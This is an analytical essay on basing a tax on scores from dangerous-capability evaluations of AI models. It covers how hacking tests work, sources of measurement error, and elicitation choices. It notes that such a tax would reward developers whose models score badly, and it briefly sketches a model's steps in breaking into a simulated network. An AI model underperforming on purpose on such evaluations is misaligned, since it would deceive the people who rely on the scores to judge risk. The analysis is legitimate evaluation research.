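# Measurement error in dangerous-capability evaluations as a basis for tax liability

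## How a capability test could set a tax bill

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent testers run them too. So far the results have mostly informed safety decisions, such as whether to release a model and with what protections. In principle, a legislature could also use the results to tax developers according to what their models can do, instead of taxing the computing power used in training or the revenue the models bring in.

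Using capability tests to set a tax bill would place greater demands on them than any use so far. A developer billed 100 million dollars will want to know how the tester arrived at the score and whether a second test would have given the same one. Whether a capability tax is workable depends a good deal on the answers.

### From one task to a pass rate

A hacking test usually consists of many separate tasks, each with a definite answer. For a typical task, the tester sets up two simulated computers with no connection to the internet. One runs a small company website with a deliberate security flaw and holds a file containing a secret string of characters, the "flag". The other gives the model a command line and ordinary hacking tools. The model receives a short instruction that states the target's address and tells it to find the flag.

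From there a simple program runs a loop. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The model might scan the target for open services, find the website, and try odd inputs in the search box until an error message reveals that the site passes whatever visitors type straight to its database. It can use that flaw to make the database print the administrator's scrambled password. It then runs a guessing program to recover the original password, logs in and reads the file.

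The checking program records a pass if the model submits the right string and a fail if the model first uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may process and produce on one task. Under this kind of scoring, a model that got as far as the administrator's password gets a zero, the same score as a model that never found the website.

The pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes, so a model that captures 90 flags out of 200 has a pass rate of 45%. That figure depends on the tester's choices about tools, instructions, number of attempts and budget. Making these choices to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

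Developers already attach consequences to capability test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework in 2023 or 2024 that ties levels of capability to safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters that block dangerous requests. Developers can apply these safeguards even when the results leave a lot of doubt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant line for help with weapons. It switched on its stricter protections because it could not rule this out, which was enough under its own policy. A company may hold itself to that standard, but a tax authority would have a much harder time defending a bill it sent because it could not rule out that the money was due.

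### Why anyone would tax capability

The economic argument begins with the corrective tax, an idea from the British economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Some activities harm people who have no part in them. For example, a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and because the owner does not pay for the harm, the factory makes too much smoke. A corrective tax charges the owner an amount equal to the harm. If each tonne of smoke does 50 dollars of damage and the tax is 50 dollars a tonne, the owner will cut every tonne that costs less than 50 dollars to avoid and pay the tax on the rest.

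In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July survey of the options, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and include cyberattacks among the costs. When a developer releases a model that makes attacks easier, the losses fall mainly on victims and institutions, so the developer has little reason to count them when deciding whether to release the model.

For rare events, a corrective tax should equal the expected harm, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's release adds a 1% chance each year of an attack costing 10 billion dollars. The expected harm, and therefore the tax, would be 100 million dollars a year. The right tax would be 10 million dollars a year if the chance were really 0.1%, and 1 billion if it were 10%.

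Nobody currently has a reliable way to choose among such figures. For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen write that "capability, probability, and expected harm are inherently speculative". They are only slightly more hopeful about estimating the harm from cyberattacks, because it is uncertain until misuse occurs, and it is hard to forecast who the attackers will be or which capabilities they will exploit. They think a tax on unusually high profits, which is not based on an estimate of the harm, may suit the risks of large models.

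This is a serious objection to a corrective tax on dangerous models, whatever its base. But capability is the only one of the three listed quantities that a tester can measure, which is a large part of the appeal of a capability tax.

The main alternative to test scores as a tax base is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists its advantages: compute is quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, officials can verify it afterwards, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. In a GPT-4-era blog post, *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a tax on training runs that would rise faster than the size of the run. He was replying to Brian Slesinsky, who preferred a small tax on each use of a model and doubted that researchers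 would ever agree on a one-dimensional measure of machine intelligence. That doubt applies fully to a tax on test scores.

Compute is an unstable measure because the capability that a given amount produces rises over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model trained three years after a law took effect would perform like one trained with sixteen times as much compute on the law's first day. Developers can also add a good deal of capability after the main training run, using far less compute, by training the model further on particular tasks or teaching it to use tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules built on features such as training compute "may quickly become out of date". Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle and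 expect firms to restructure around them. Even the article in favour of compute thresholds recommends them as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and says that they do not indicate precisely how harmful a model may be.

Taxing developers on capability scores avoids the drift, because two developers whose models hack equally well owe the same, even if one used a tenth of the compute. This advantage depends mostly on the scores being accurate. A compute tax would have errors too, partly because there is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute.

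### The law in December 2026

No capability tax appears to be in force or set out in a detailed bill. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists local, state and federal options in the United States, from taxes on data-centre electricity and chips to taxes on robotaxis and layoffs, and none of its 34 headings mentions capability or test scores. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) reviews the bills and drafts of summer 2026 and describes taxes on data-centre receipts, electricity, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and company shares. Both cover only the United States, so they would not include a levy in another country.

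Two bills in Congress come closest to taxing developers for the models themselves. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would take half the equity of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. A company can fall under it by developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training methods improve, evidently to account for changes in how much compute a given capability requires.

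The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax the use of models. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), large companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions, both rising with unemployment. Under either bill, two models with the same compute and sales would generate the same tax, even if one were far better at hacking.

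Capability does appear in bills unrelated to tax. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute, as King & Spalding explain in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Developers would have to give federal testers access to any model that meets the definition, but they would not need approval to release it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further bills that would set up government evaluations of advanced AI and let officials block dangerous models.

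The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both compute and testing to decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and so carry extra duties. Ordinarily compute decides, because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, and the criteria it must weigh include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, its size and its number of users. The extra duties are to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can be fined for breaching these duties, but they owe nothing merely because a model scored well.

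The closest proposals to a capability tax are in the academic literature, and they reward good scores on safety. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose using the tax system to encourage safety work, with industry benchmarks helping officials tell real work from work done for show. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy, but worry that firms would pass the tests while barely changing the underlying risk. Under a tax on dangerous capability, a developer would instead save money by having its model do badly on the test.

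### An example levy and its errors

There is no statute to examine, so this section uses a hypothetical tax. A government agency keeps 200 hacking tasks secret from developers and tests every covered model on all of them once a year. If a model passes at least half, its developer owes 100 million dollars for that year; otherwise, the developer owes nothing. This is a threshold charge, so the 100th task passed adds the full 100 million dollars to the bill and no other task adds anything.

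The same agency could instead levy a proportional charge of 2 million dollars for each percentage point of tasks passed. At 50%, the bill is again 100 million. Each task is worth half a percentage point, so each additional task passed adds 1 million. A developer whose model passes 30% of the tasks would owe nothing under the threshold charge but owes 60 million under this one, and a developer whose model passes all of them owes 200 million.

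To judge whether either bill is wrong, we have to compare the score with the model's true capability. True capability here means the pass rate the model would average over endless repetition on tasks of this kind, with no leaked answers and a tester who drew out its best performance. Nobody observes this rate directly. Scores differ from it in two ways that need different remedies.

Random error makes scores vary from one test to the next in no consistent direction. A model with a true capability of 49% may pass 96 tasks on Monday and 101 on Thursday, even if nothing has changed. Its developer would owe no threshold charge on Monday's result but 100 million dollars on Thursday's. The proportional bill would rise only from 96 million to 101 million, and the correct bill is 98 million. The average of many runs approaches 49%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score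 and the average that endless repetition would give.

Bias is error that pushes scores in one direction, and repeating the test does not reduce it. A model with a true capability of 55% may average 45% over a thousand runs if the agency's token budget cuts it off in the middle of long tasks. Bias can also inflate a score, for instance if some of the sealed tasks have leaked and the model has learned their solutions in training.

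Under the threshold charge, either kind of error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A false positive is a model that the agency charges even though its true capability is below the threshold, and a false negative is one that it doesn't charge even though its true capability is above it. The proportional charge has no threshold, so errors make the bill too high or too low. Four invented cases show the difference, with the correct amount in brackets.

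| What happened | True capability | Score | Threshold charge | Proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky run | 49% | 50.5% | $100m ($0): false positive | $101m ($98m) |
| Unlucky run | 51% | 49% | $0 ($100m): false negative | $98m ($102m) |
| Token budget too small | 55% | 45% | $0 ($100m): false negative | $90m ($110m) |
| Leaked tasks | 40% | 52% | $100m ($0): false positive | $104m ($80m) |

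All four are errors in reading the score. Even if the agency could eliminate them and establish that a model passes exactly half the tasks, it would not follow that the model does $100 million of harm a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and a pass rate measures neither. One developer might let anyone download its model and run it without restrictions, while another might offer an equally capable model only to vetted customers and filter their requests. The risks are very different, but both developers would owe the same amount under the example levy.

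A legislature could accept that a hacking score is only a rough proxy for harm. Britain taxes older cars by engine size, even though each extra litre doesn't do a fixed amount of damage. A levy on hacking scores could work the same way, but it would be corrective only in a loose sense. Errors in measuring the score are harder to accept. If the statute bases the tax on the score, a developer whose model the agency has mismeasured owes the wrong amount by the law's own terms.

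## Why the same model scores differently on repeated tests

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes gave two models the same 79 hacking tasks several times. One model passed 39 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The other model had mixed results on 45 tasks, or 57% of the test. An agency that tested either model once would have recorded one of many possible scores.

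Some of the variation in a model's scores across repeated tests comes from the model, and some can come from the servers, the grader and the tasks. An agency can remove parts of it by spending more money or taking more care, but one part depends on how the legislature words the tax.

### Chance in the model's output

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. In a hacking task, a single draw can determine whether the model starts by scanning for open services or by guessing passwords. The output of its first command becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a small early difference tends to grow.

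In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores varied between repeated runs of a coding test of 500 real software bugs. They combined three models, two programs that run the model in a loop and two temperature settings, and ran the whole test ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 percentage points in the steadiest configuration and by 6.0 in the least steady. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

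Pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one task, the model had to change a component of Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. It then wrote in one run that it would search for the component, and in the other that it would check the source code. The first wording led it to search a single file, where it put the new code in the wrong place and failed. After the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

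Both of those runs were at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and repeated runs should in theory be identical. But rounding depends on how the server groups and orders its calculations, and that can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities it picks. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread of scores in any configuration, but it changed some averages a great deal. With one of the two control programs, the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tax agency that lowered the temperature to get consistent results would have underestimated that model's score by 11 points.

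*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a statistical reason not to change the temperature. On a true-or-false test, a model's chance of a right answer might range evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At an ideal temperature of zero, the model would always get the questions above 50% right and those below 50% wrong. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, but the variance between questions would triple, so the score would depend more on which questions the tester happened to choose.

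The variation also shows up in security tests. Breaking into networks is a different job from fixing bugs, but the model works through the same loop of commands and outputs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on finding 95 known security flaws in real software, with four passes each. When a model found a flaw at least once, it missed the same flaw on at least one other pass 62% of the time. Another model judged whether each report matched the known flaw, so some of the inconsistency may come from the judge. Stronger models would probably find these flaws more reliably. But a model near the example levy's threshold fails about half the tasks by definition, and many of the 200 tasks are likely to be at the edge of its ability.

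### Servers and time limits

Each attempt at a task runs in a container, an isolated part of a server with its own allowance of memory and processing power. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six different allowances on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks. The allowances ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

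Part of the difference came from crashes. Under strict enforcement, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts, often because the system shut down a container that had briefly exceeded its memory limit. Tripling the allowance cut the error rate to 2.1%. The pass rate barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Above three times the recommended amounts, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points more, and fewer crashes explain less than half of that increase. The model could also use methods that need a lot of memory. One task involves fitting a statistical model, and some AI models start by installing several large software packages. With little memory, the container fails during the installation, before the model writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and pass under either setting. Tight and generous limits therefore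 test slightly different abilities. The effect depends on how demanding the tasks are. On 227 problems from a coding test, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Time limits can matter more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the model fixed and changed only the program that runs it in a loop, which lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. Most of the drop came from tasks running out of time, since the gap closed when they raised the limit for each task. Under a tight limit, a slow server can turn a pass into a fail. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. A token budget can also cut a task short, but a busy server does not change how much the model can do within it.

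An agency could remove much of this error by paying for enough computing power. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since taken roughly this approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, chose settings that did not affect the final results, and gave every task an eight-hour limit. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

### Graders and faulty tasks

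The grader in the example levy compares two strings, so it would always score the same answer the same way. Other tests need a person or a model to judge the work, but even then the judge may not be the main source of variation. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs, with an identical setup, of a coding test that combined a model's judgements with formal checks of whether the finished work was correct. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score. Of 32 test points, the tested model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run and had mixed results on the other 16.

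A consistent grader can still be wrong. In CyberGym, a hacking test with 1,507 tasks, the model receives a description of a known flaw in a program and must produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs the input on the flawed version and a repaired one, and records a pass if only the flawed version crashes. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, rechecked one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. On a task about HarfBuzz, a font-handling library, the model had triggered a different flaw, but it passed because the repaired version also fixed that flaw. When Ding and Wu counted only inputs that they could match to the intended flaw, the pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. A language model made many of those judgements, so the second figure is approximate.

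The lower figure may not be the better one for a tax, because a model that finds a different real flaw in the program has also shown that it can hack. The two figures differ by 6.6 points, so a statute would have to specify which one counts. The grader also made errors in the opposite direction. In 20 tasks, the model seems to have triggered the intended flaw but got no credit because the repaired version crashed too.

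Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and the official repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

Buchanan and colleagues checked the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and a model acting as judge, and found defects in 28 (31%). Terminal-Bench (2026), which announced the corrected version in May, sorted the faults into three groups. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the test came out. Eight did not allow enough computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match the grader, such as a task that asked for a query in one database language and checked for another. After the repairs, the score of one combination of model and control program rose by 12.1 points.

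A task that nobody can pass is a source of bias, because it lowers the score by the same amount in every run. But the nine tasks with outdated software worked at first and broke later, so a model tested before and after they broke would score differently without having changed. Repeating the test a hundred times on either date would not reveal the problem.

The faults barely changed the order of the models. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958 between the scores before and after the repairs, where 1 would mean the same order. That is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but a tax authority also needs the scores themselves to be right. If a model scored 42% on the faulty tasks and 54% after the repairs, its developer would go from owing nothing to owing 100 million dollars under the example levy, even if the model's rank stayed the same.

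Hazard tests are unlikely to have fewer faults. In the government exercise, Seah and colleagues used a model to scan the records of the simpler of two sets of hacking tasks. In about half the runs, the tested model had tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. The scan also found failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. Some of these failures may have been the tested model's own mistakes, and the scan does not show how many attempts would have passed without them. Still, testers have good reason to cut a hacking test off from the internet, and tasks that turn out to need a connection will then fail.

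### The size of the error

Even with perfect servers, graders and tasks, the agency's 200 tasks would be only one possible selection. A model might score higher or lower on another 200 of the same kind. Miller handles this by treating the tasks on a test as random draws from a very large imaginary pool of similar tasks, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

If a model's chances of passing each task in the stock average p, a single result, scored 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p). A share r of this variance comes from differences between tasks, because some are easier for the model than others. The rest comes from differences between attempts at the same task. If r is 1, the model either always passes a given task or always fails it, so repeating the test adds no information. If r is 0, the model has the same chance of passing every task.

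When the tester runs N tasks K times each and averages all the results, the variance of the pass rate is:

**[r + (1 − r)/K] × p(1 − p)/N**

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, while running the same tasks more times reduces only the within-task part. Miller derives the same split, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula.

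Mustahsan and colleagues also measured r, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. They had most of their models attempt each question 64 times on two research tests. GAIA questions take several steps and often a web search, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. GPT-4o had the lowest value, 0.30, on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly, with an r of 0.63.

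Other tests give similar figures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Even so, of the 24 tasks the model passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. The coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues allows a rough check. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is what the formula predicts if r is about 0.5.

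An r of 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for the example levy, if a little low. It corresponds roughly to a model with an 85% chance of passing each task in one half of the test and a 15% chance in the other half. A real agency would have to estimate r for each model, since r depends on the model as well as the tasks.

For a model whose true capability is exactly 50%, p(1 − p)/N is 0.25 divided by 200, or 0.00125. With one run, the bracket in the formula equals 1 whatever the value of r, and the standard error is 3.5 points, or seven tasks. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the average, which for this model means between 43% and 57%. With eight runs, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 0.5625, and the standard error falls to 2.7 points. It never falls below 2.5 points, however many runs the agency pays for, because every run uses the same 200 tasks. Seah and colleagues similarly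 found that uncertainty in the hacking tests fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Adding new tasks reduces the standard error much more than repeating the same ones. Running 200 tasks eight times takes 1,600 attempts. If the agency instead ran 1,600 different tasks once each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, less than half as large. But somebody would have to write, check and guard 1,400 more sealed tasks.

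### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats tasks as independent draws, but tests often contain families of similar tasks. Miller found that accounting for these families made the standard error up to three times as large on a widely used reading test, where many questions share a passage. Hacking tasks could have the same problem if their writers produce several variants of one flaw. In the extreme case, a model would always pass or fail all the tasks in a family together. A test with 20 families of ten tasks would then give the agency only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be 11 points.

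Repeated runs may not be independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, used repeated results from a mathematics competition and a test of tool use to compare two statistical models. In the standard one, a pass depends only on the AI model's ability, the task's difficulty and chance. The other allows for extra variation, and it fitted markedly better on both tests. The usual methods ranked the AI models almost perfectly but substantially understated the uncertainty. Simecek and colleagues also found this extra variation in their search for security flaws.

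The excess could arise because a model is unusually good or bad at particular tasks for reasons that its overall ability does not capture. That would be harmless here, because r already includes all differences between tasks. The excess could also come from conditions shared by a whole session, such as an overloaded server, which would be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that such conditions typically move the entire score by 1 point from one day to the next. Eight runs on one day would all share that day's error, while eight runs on different days would average most of it out. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days for this reason.

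*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual error formulas badly understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks, such as the one in the example levy. The problem is mild for 200 independent tasks and a pass rate near 50%, but it would be more serious with 30 tasks or a pass rate close to 0 or 100%.

Most of these measurements come from coding and research tests, so the amount of variation will not be exactly the same in hazard tests. The same causes should affect any test in which a model works through a long series of commands, and the two security studies suggest that scores on security tests vary at least as much. Refusals may add to the variation, since a model trained to decline dangerous requests might refuse a hacking task on one attempt and carry it out on the next. Servers and time limits are less likely to affect scores on written biology questions,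 but unless the questions are multiple-choice, they need a grader who can judge written answers.

### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

So far the 200 sealed tasks have served as a sample of hacking tasks in general. A legislature could instead make those 200 tasks the legal standard, so that a developer owes the charge if its model passes at least half of them on average. The model's true capability would then be its average score on these tasks over endless repeated runs. No developer could complain that the selection of tasks was unlucky, because liability would depend only on these 200.

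In the formula, the r inside the bracket disappears and only (1 − r)/K remains. For the example levy, with r at 0.5 and a true capability of 50%, the standard errors are:

| Runs of each task | Tasks are a sample | Tasks are the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 8 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.5 points | 0 |

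NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction in its February 2026 *New Report*. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The report leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, depending on the purpose of the evaluation, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

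Whether the 200 tasks are treated as the standard itself or as a sample of possible tasks could decide a tax case in court. Suppose a model averages 52% over eight runs. If the tasks are the standard, that average is more than two standard errors above the 50% threshold, and the agency has good evidence that the developer owes the tax. Results on other tasks would be irrelevant, so the developer could dispute only how the agency ran and graded the test. If the tasks are a sample, the same average is less than one standard error above the threshold. The developer could then plausibly argue that 200 other tasks would have put its model below 50%, and it might call an expert to present such tasks as evidence.

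Using a fixed set of tasks also lets the agency detect small differences between models, but only with many runs. To have an 80% chance of telling a model at 51% from one at 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency would need to run each of the 200 tasks about 49 times, or 9,800 attempts. If the tasks are a sample, no number of runs on 200 tasks would be enough. The agency would need about 19,600 different tasks, each run once.

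The legislature gives up the claim to be taxing hacking ability in general. How a model would do on other tasks is as uncertain as before, but that uncertainty no longer affects whether the tax bill is legally correct. Developers of two models with equal general ability could owe different amounts because one model happened to be better at the kinds of flaw on the list. If the 200 tasks were unusually easy for their kind, they could also push several developers over the tax threshold together. Competitors would at least face the same test, and Miller shows that when two models do badly on the same tasks, using those tasks for both cancels part of the error in comparing them.

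The task list is also hard to keep fixed. The agency can hide the tasks from developers, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a precedent, a NIST programme announced in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But sealed tasks can leak, and careful testers keep finding faults in them. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public, and repaired 19 others. Its version rules require running the models again after adding tasks, correcting their instructions or adjusting the resources a model may use. If only the grader changes, the existing attempts are regraded.

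In a tax statute, each such change would alter the standard that decides who owes the tax. If the agency replaced all 200 tasks every year, an unchanged model's score would typically move by about 3.5 points from one year to the next, even with unlimited runs. The agency could reduce this movement by replacing a few tasks at a time and running old models on the new tasks before those tasks count. The statute would still need a rule for tasks found to be faulty after the bills have gone out. If the agency drops such a task, some developers near the threshold may be due a refund, and others may owe 100 million dollars for a year they thought was settled.

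## How the tester's effort changes the score

Averaging eight runs reduces the random error in a score, but not the bias from weak tools, poor instructions or a small token budget. That bias can be several times as large as the random error.

A pass is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a fail. A model that captures the flag on a task it has never seen can evidently do that task. A model that fails may be unable to do it, or the tester may have stopped it too early or given it poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

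Weak testing mostly produces false negatives, so poor elicitation would rarely raise a developer's tax bill. It would instead reduce tax revenue, and the developers of some dangerous models would pay nothing.

### Attempts, software, prompts and extra training

If the agency runs each task ten times, it can average the results or count a task as passed when any attempt succeeds. The model in the earlier example averages 50%, with an 85% chance of passing each easier task and a 15% chance of passing each harder one. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For ten attempts, that is 80% on the harder tasks and almost 100% on the easier ones. The model would therefore score about 90% under the any-success rule, and its proportional charge would rise from 100 million dollars to 180 million. This rule may be closer to the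 real danger, since a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, although failed attempts can also alert the victim.

A tester can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Repeated submissions added 6 points to the first-answer score on a set of hard mathematics problems and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not.

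Telling a model whether its attempts have succeeded is one of the few ways a tester can give it too much help. This feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Someone planning a biological attack has nobody to check their answers, so the same feedback in a biology test could overstate the danger.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as passed if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short attempts scored higher on average, by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 6 points on Terminal-Bench. But three of the newest models did better on the mathematics problems with one long attempt. A statute that prescribed either method would favour some developers over others.

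The program that connects the model to its tools can matter even more. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a security test. With new control software called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Later models may depend less on such software, though Barnett and Thiergart consider that very uncertain.

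Prompts and settings affect written tests as well. Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the tester chooses whether to switch this on. In the tests for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 73.2% of the questions about laboratory protocols with reasoning on, and 63.0% with it off.

Shanghai AI Lab proposed a warning threshold for help with biological weapons, set at human experts' average error rate on two laboratory tests. Experts missed 61.6% of the deliberate errors in one test and got 21% of the questions wrong in the other, for an average of 41.3%. A model crosses the threshold if its average error rate is lower than that. The best model, o4-mini, averaged about 45%, so it came close to the threshold but did not cross it.

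The testers used fairly simple prompts, no outside tools and, for these two tests, a single pass through the questions. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that with moderate or strong elicitation, models may already have passed the threshold. It did not run the stronger test, so this is a judgement, but it is plausible because the gap to the threshold was less than 4 points and switching on reasoning had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average by about 6. Under a tax based on the light test, all these models would have counted as below the threshold.

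Refusals also make it harder to measure a model's best performance. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Both models then broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. AISI cautions that these results do not describe the models with their safeguards on. A tax on capability would need to be based on the unrestricted version, which usually only the developer can provide.

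A tester can go further and train the model to hack, using examples of solved tasks. But if the agency spends a month doing this, part of the resulting capability is the agency's own work, and the developer could reasonably object to paying tax on it. The objection is weaker when the developer has published the model's files, since anyone can then do the same training. Either way, the statute would have to set how much training the agency may add.

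### Capability as a curve

The token budget is the best studied of these choices. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, describes tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and health care. The testers varied the budget and, at each level, tracked the overall success rate, how consistently a model solved a task, how many tokens it needed and the hardest task it could solve.

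A tester can measure the pass rate at several token budgets from one set of attempts. As McFadyen and colleagues explain, the tester gives every attempt a large budget and records how many tokens the model has used when it first succeeds. The pass rate at budget t is the share of attempts for which κᵢ ≤ t, where κᵢ is the number recorded for attempt i. An attempt that captures the flag after 12 million tokens counts as a fail at 10 million and a pass at 20 million.

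The method assumes that a model works the same way whatever its token budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, points out in a July note on measures of ability that someone who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. A model told that it had only 2.5 million tokens might hurry and do better than the early part of a long run suggests. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

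On AISI's hacking tasks, success rates rose steadily with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, and the latest models scored higher with over 100 million. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. On the example levy's test, 8% would be 16 tasks, and the proportional charge for them would be $16 million.

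For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out at about 5.4 points per doubling. If a model scored 40% on the example levy's test with 2.5 million tokens and improved at that rate, its developer's bill would depend on the budget:

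| Token budget per task | Score | Threshold charge | Proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40.0% | $0 | $80m |
| 5 million | 45.4% | $0 | $91m |
| 10 million | 50.8% | $100m | $102m |
| 50 million | 63.3% | $100m | $127m |

The scores at the smallest and largest budgets differ by 23 points, more than eight times the standard error of a test with 200 tasks and eight runs. Real curves are less regular than this one, but the agency's choice of budget could easily change the score more than all the random variation between runs.

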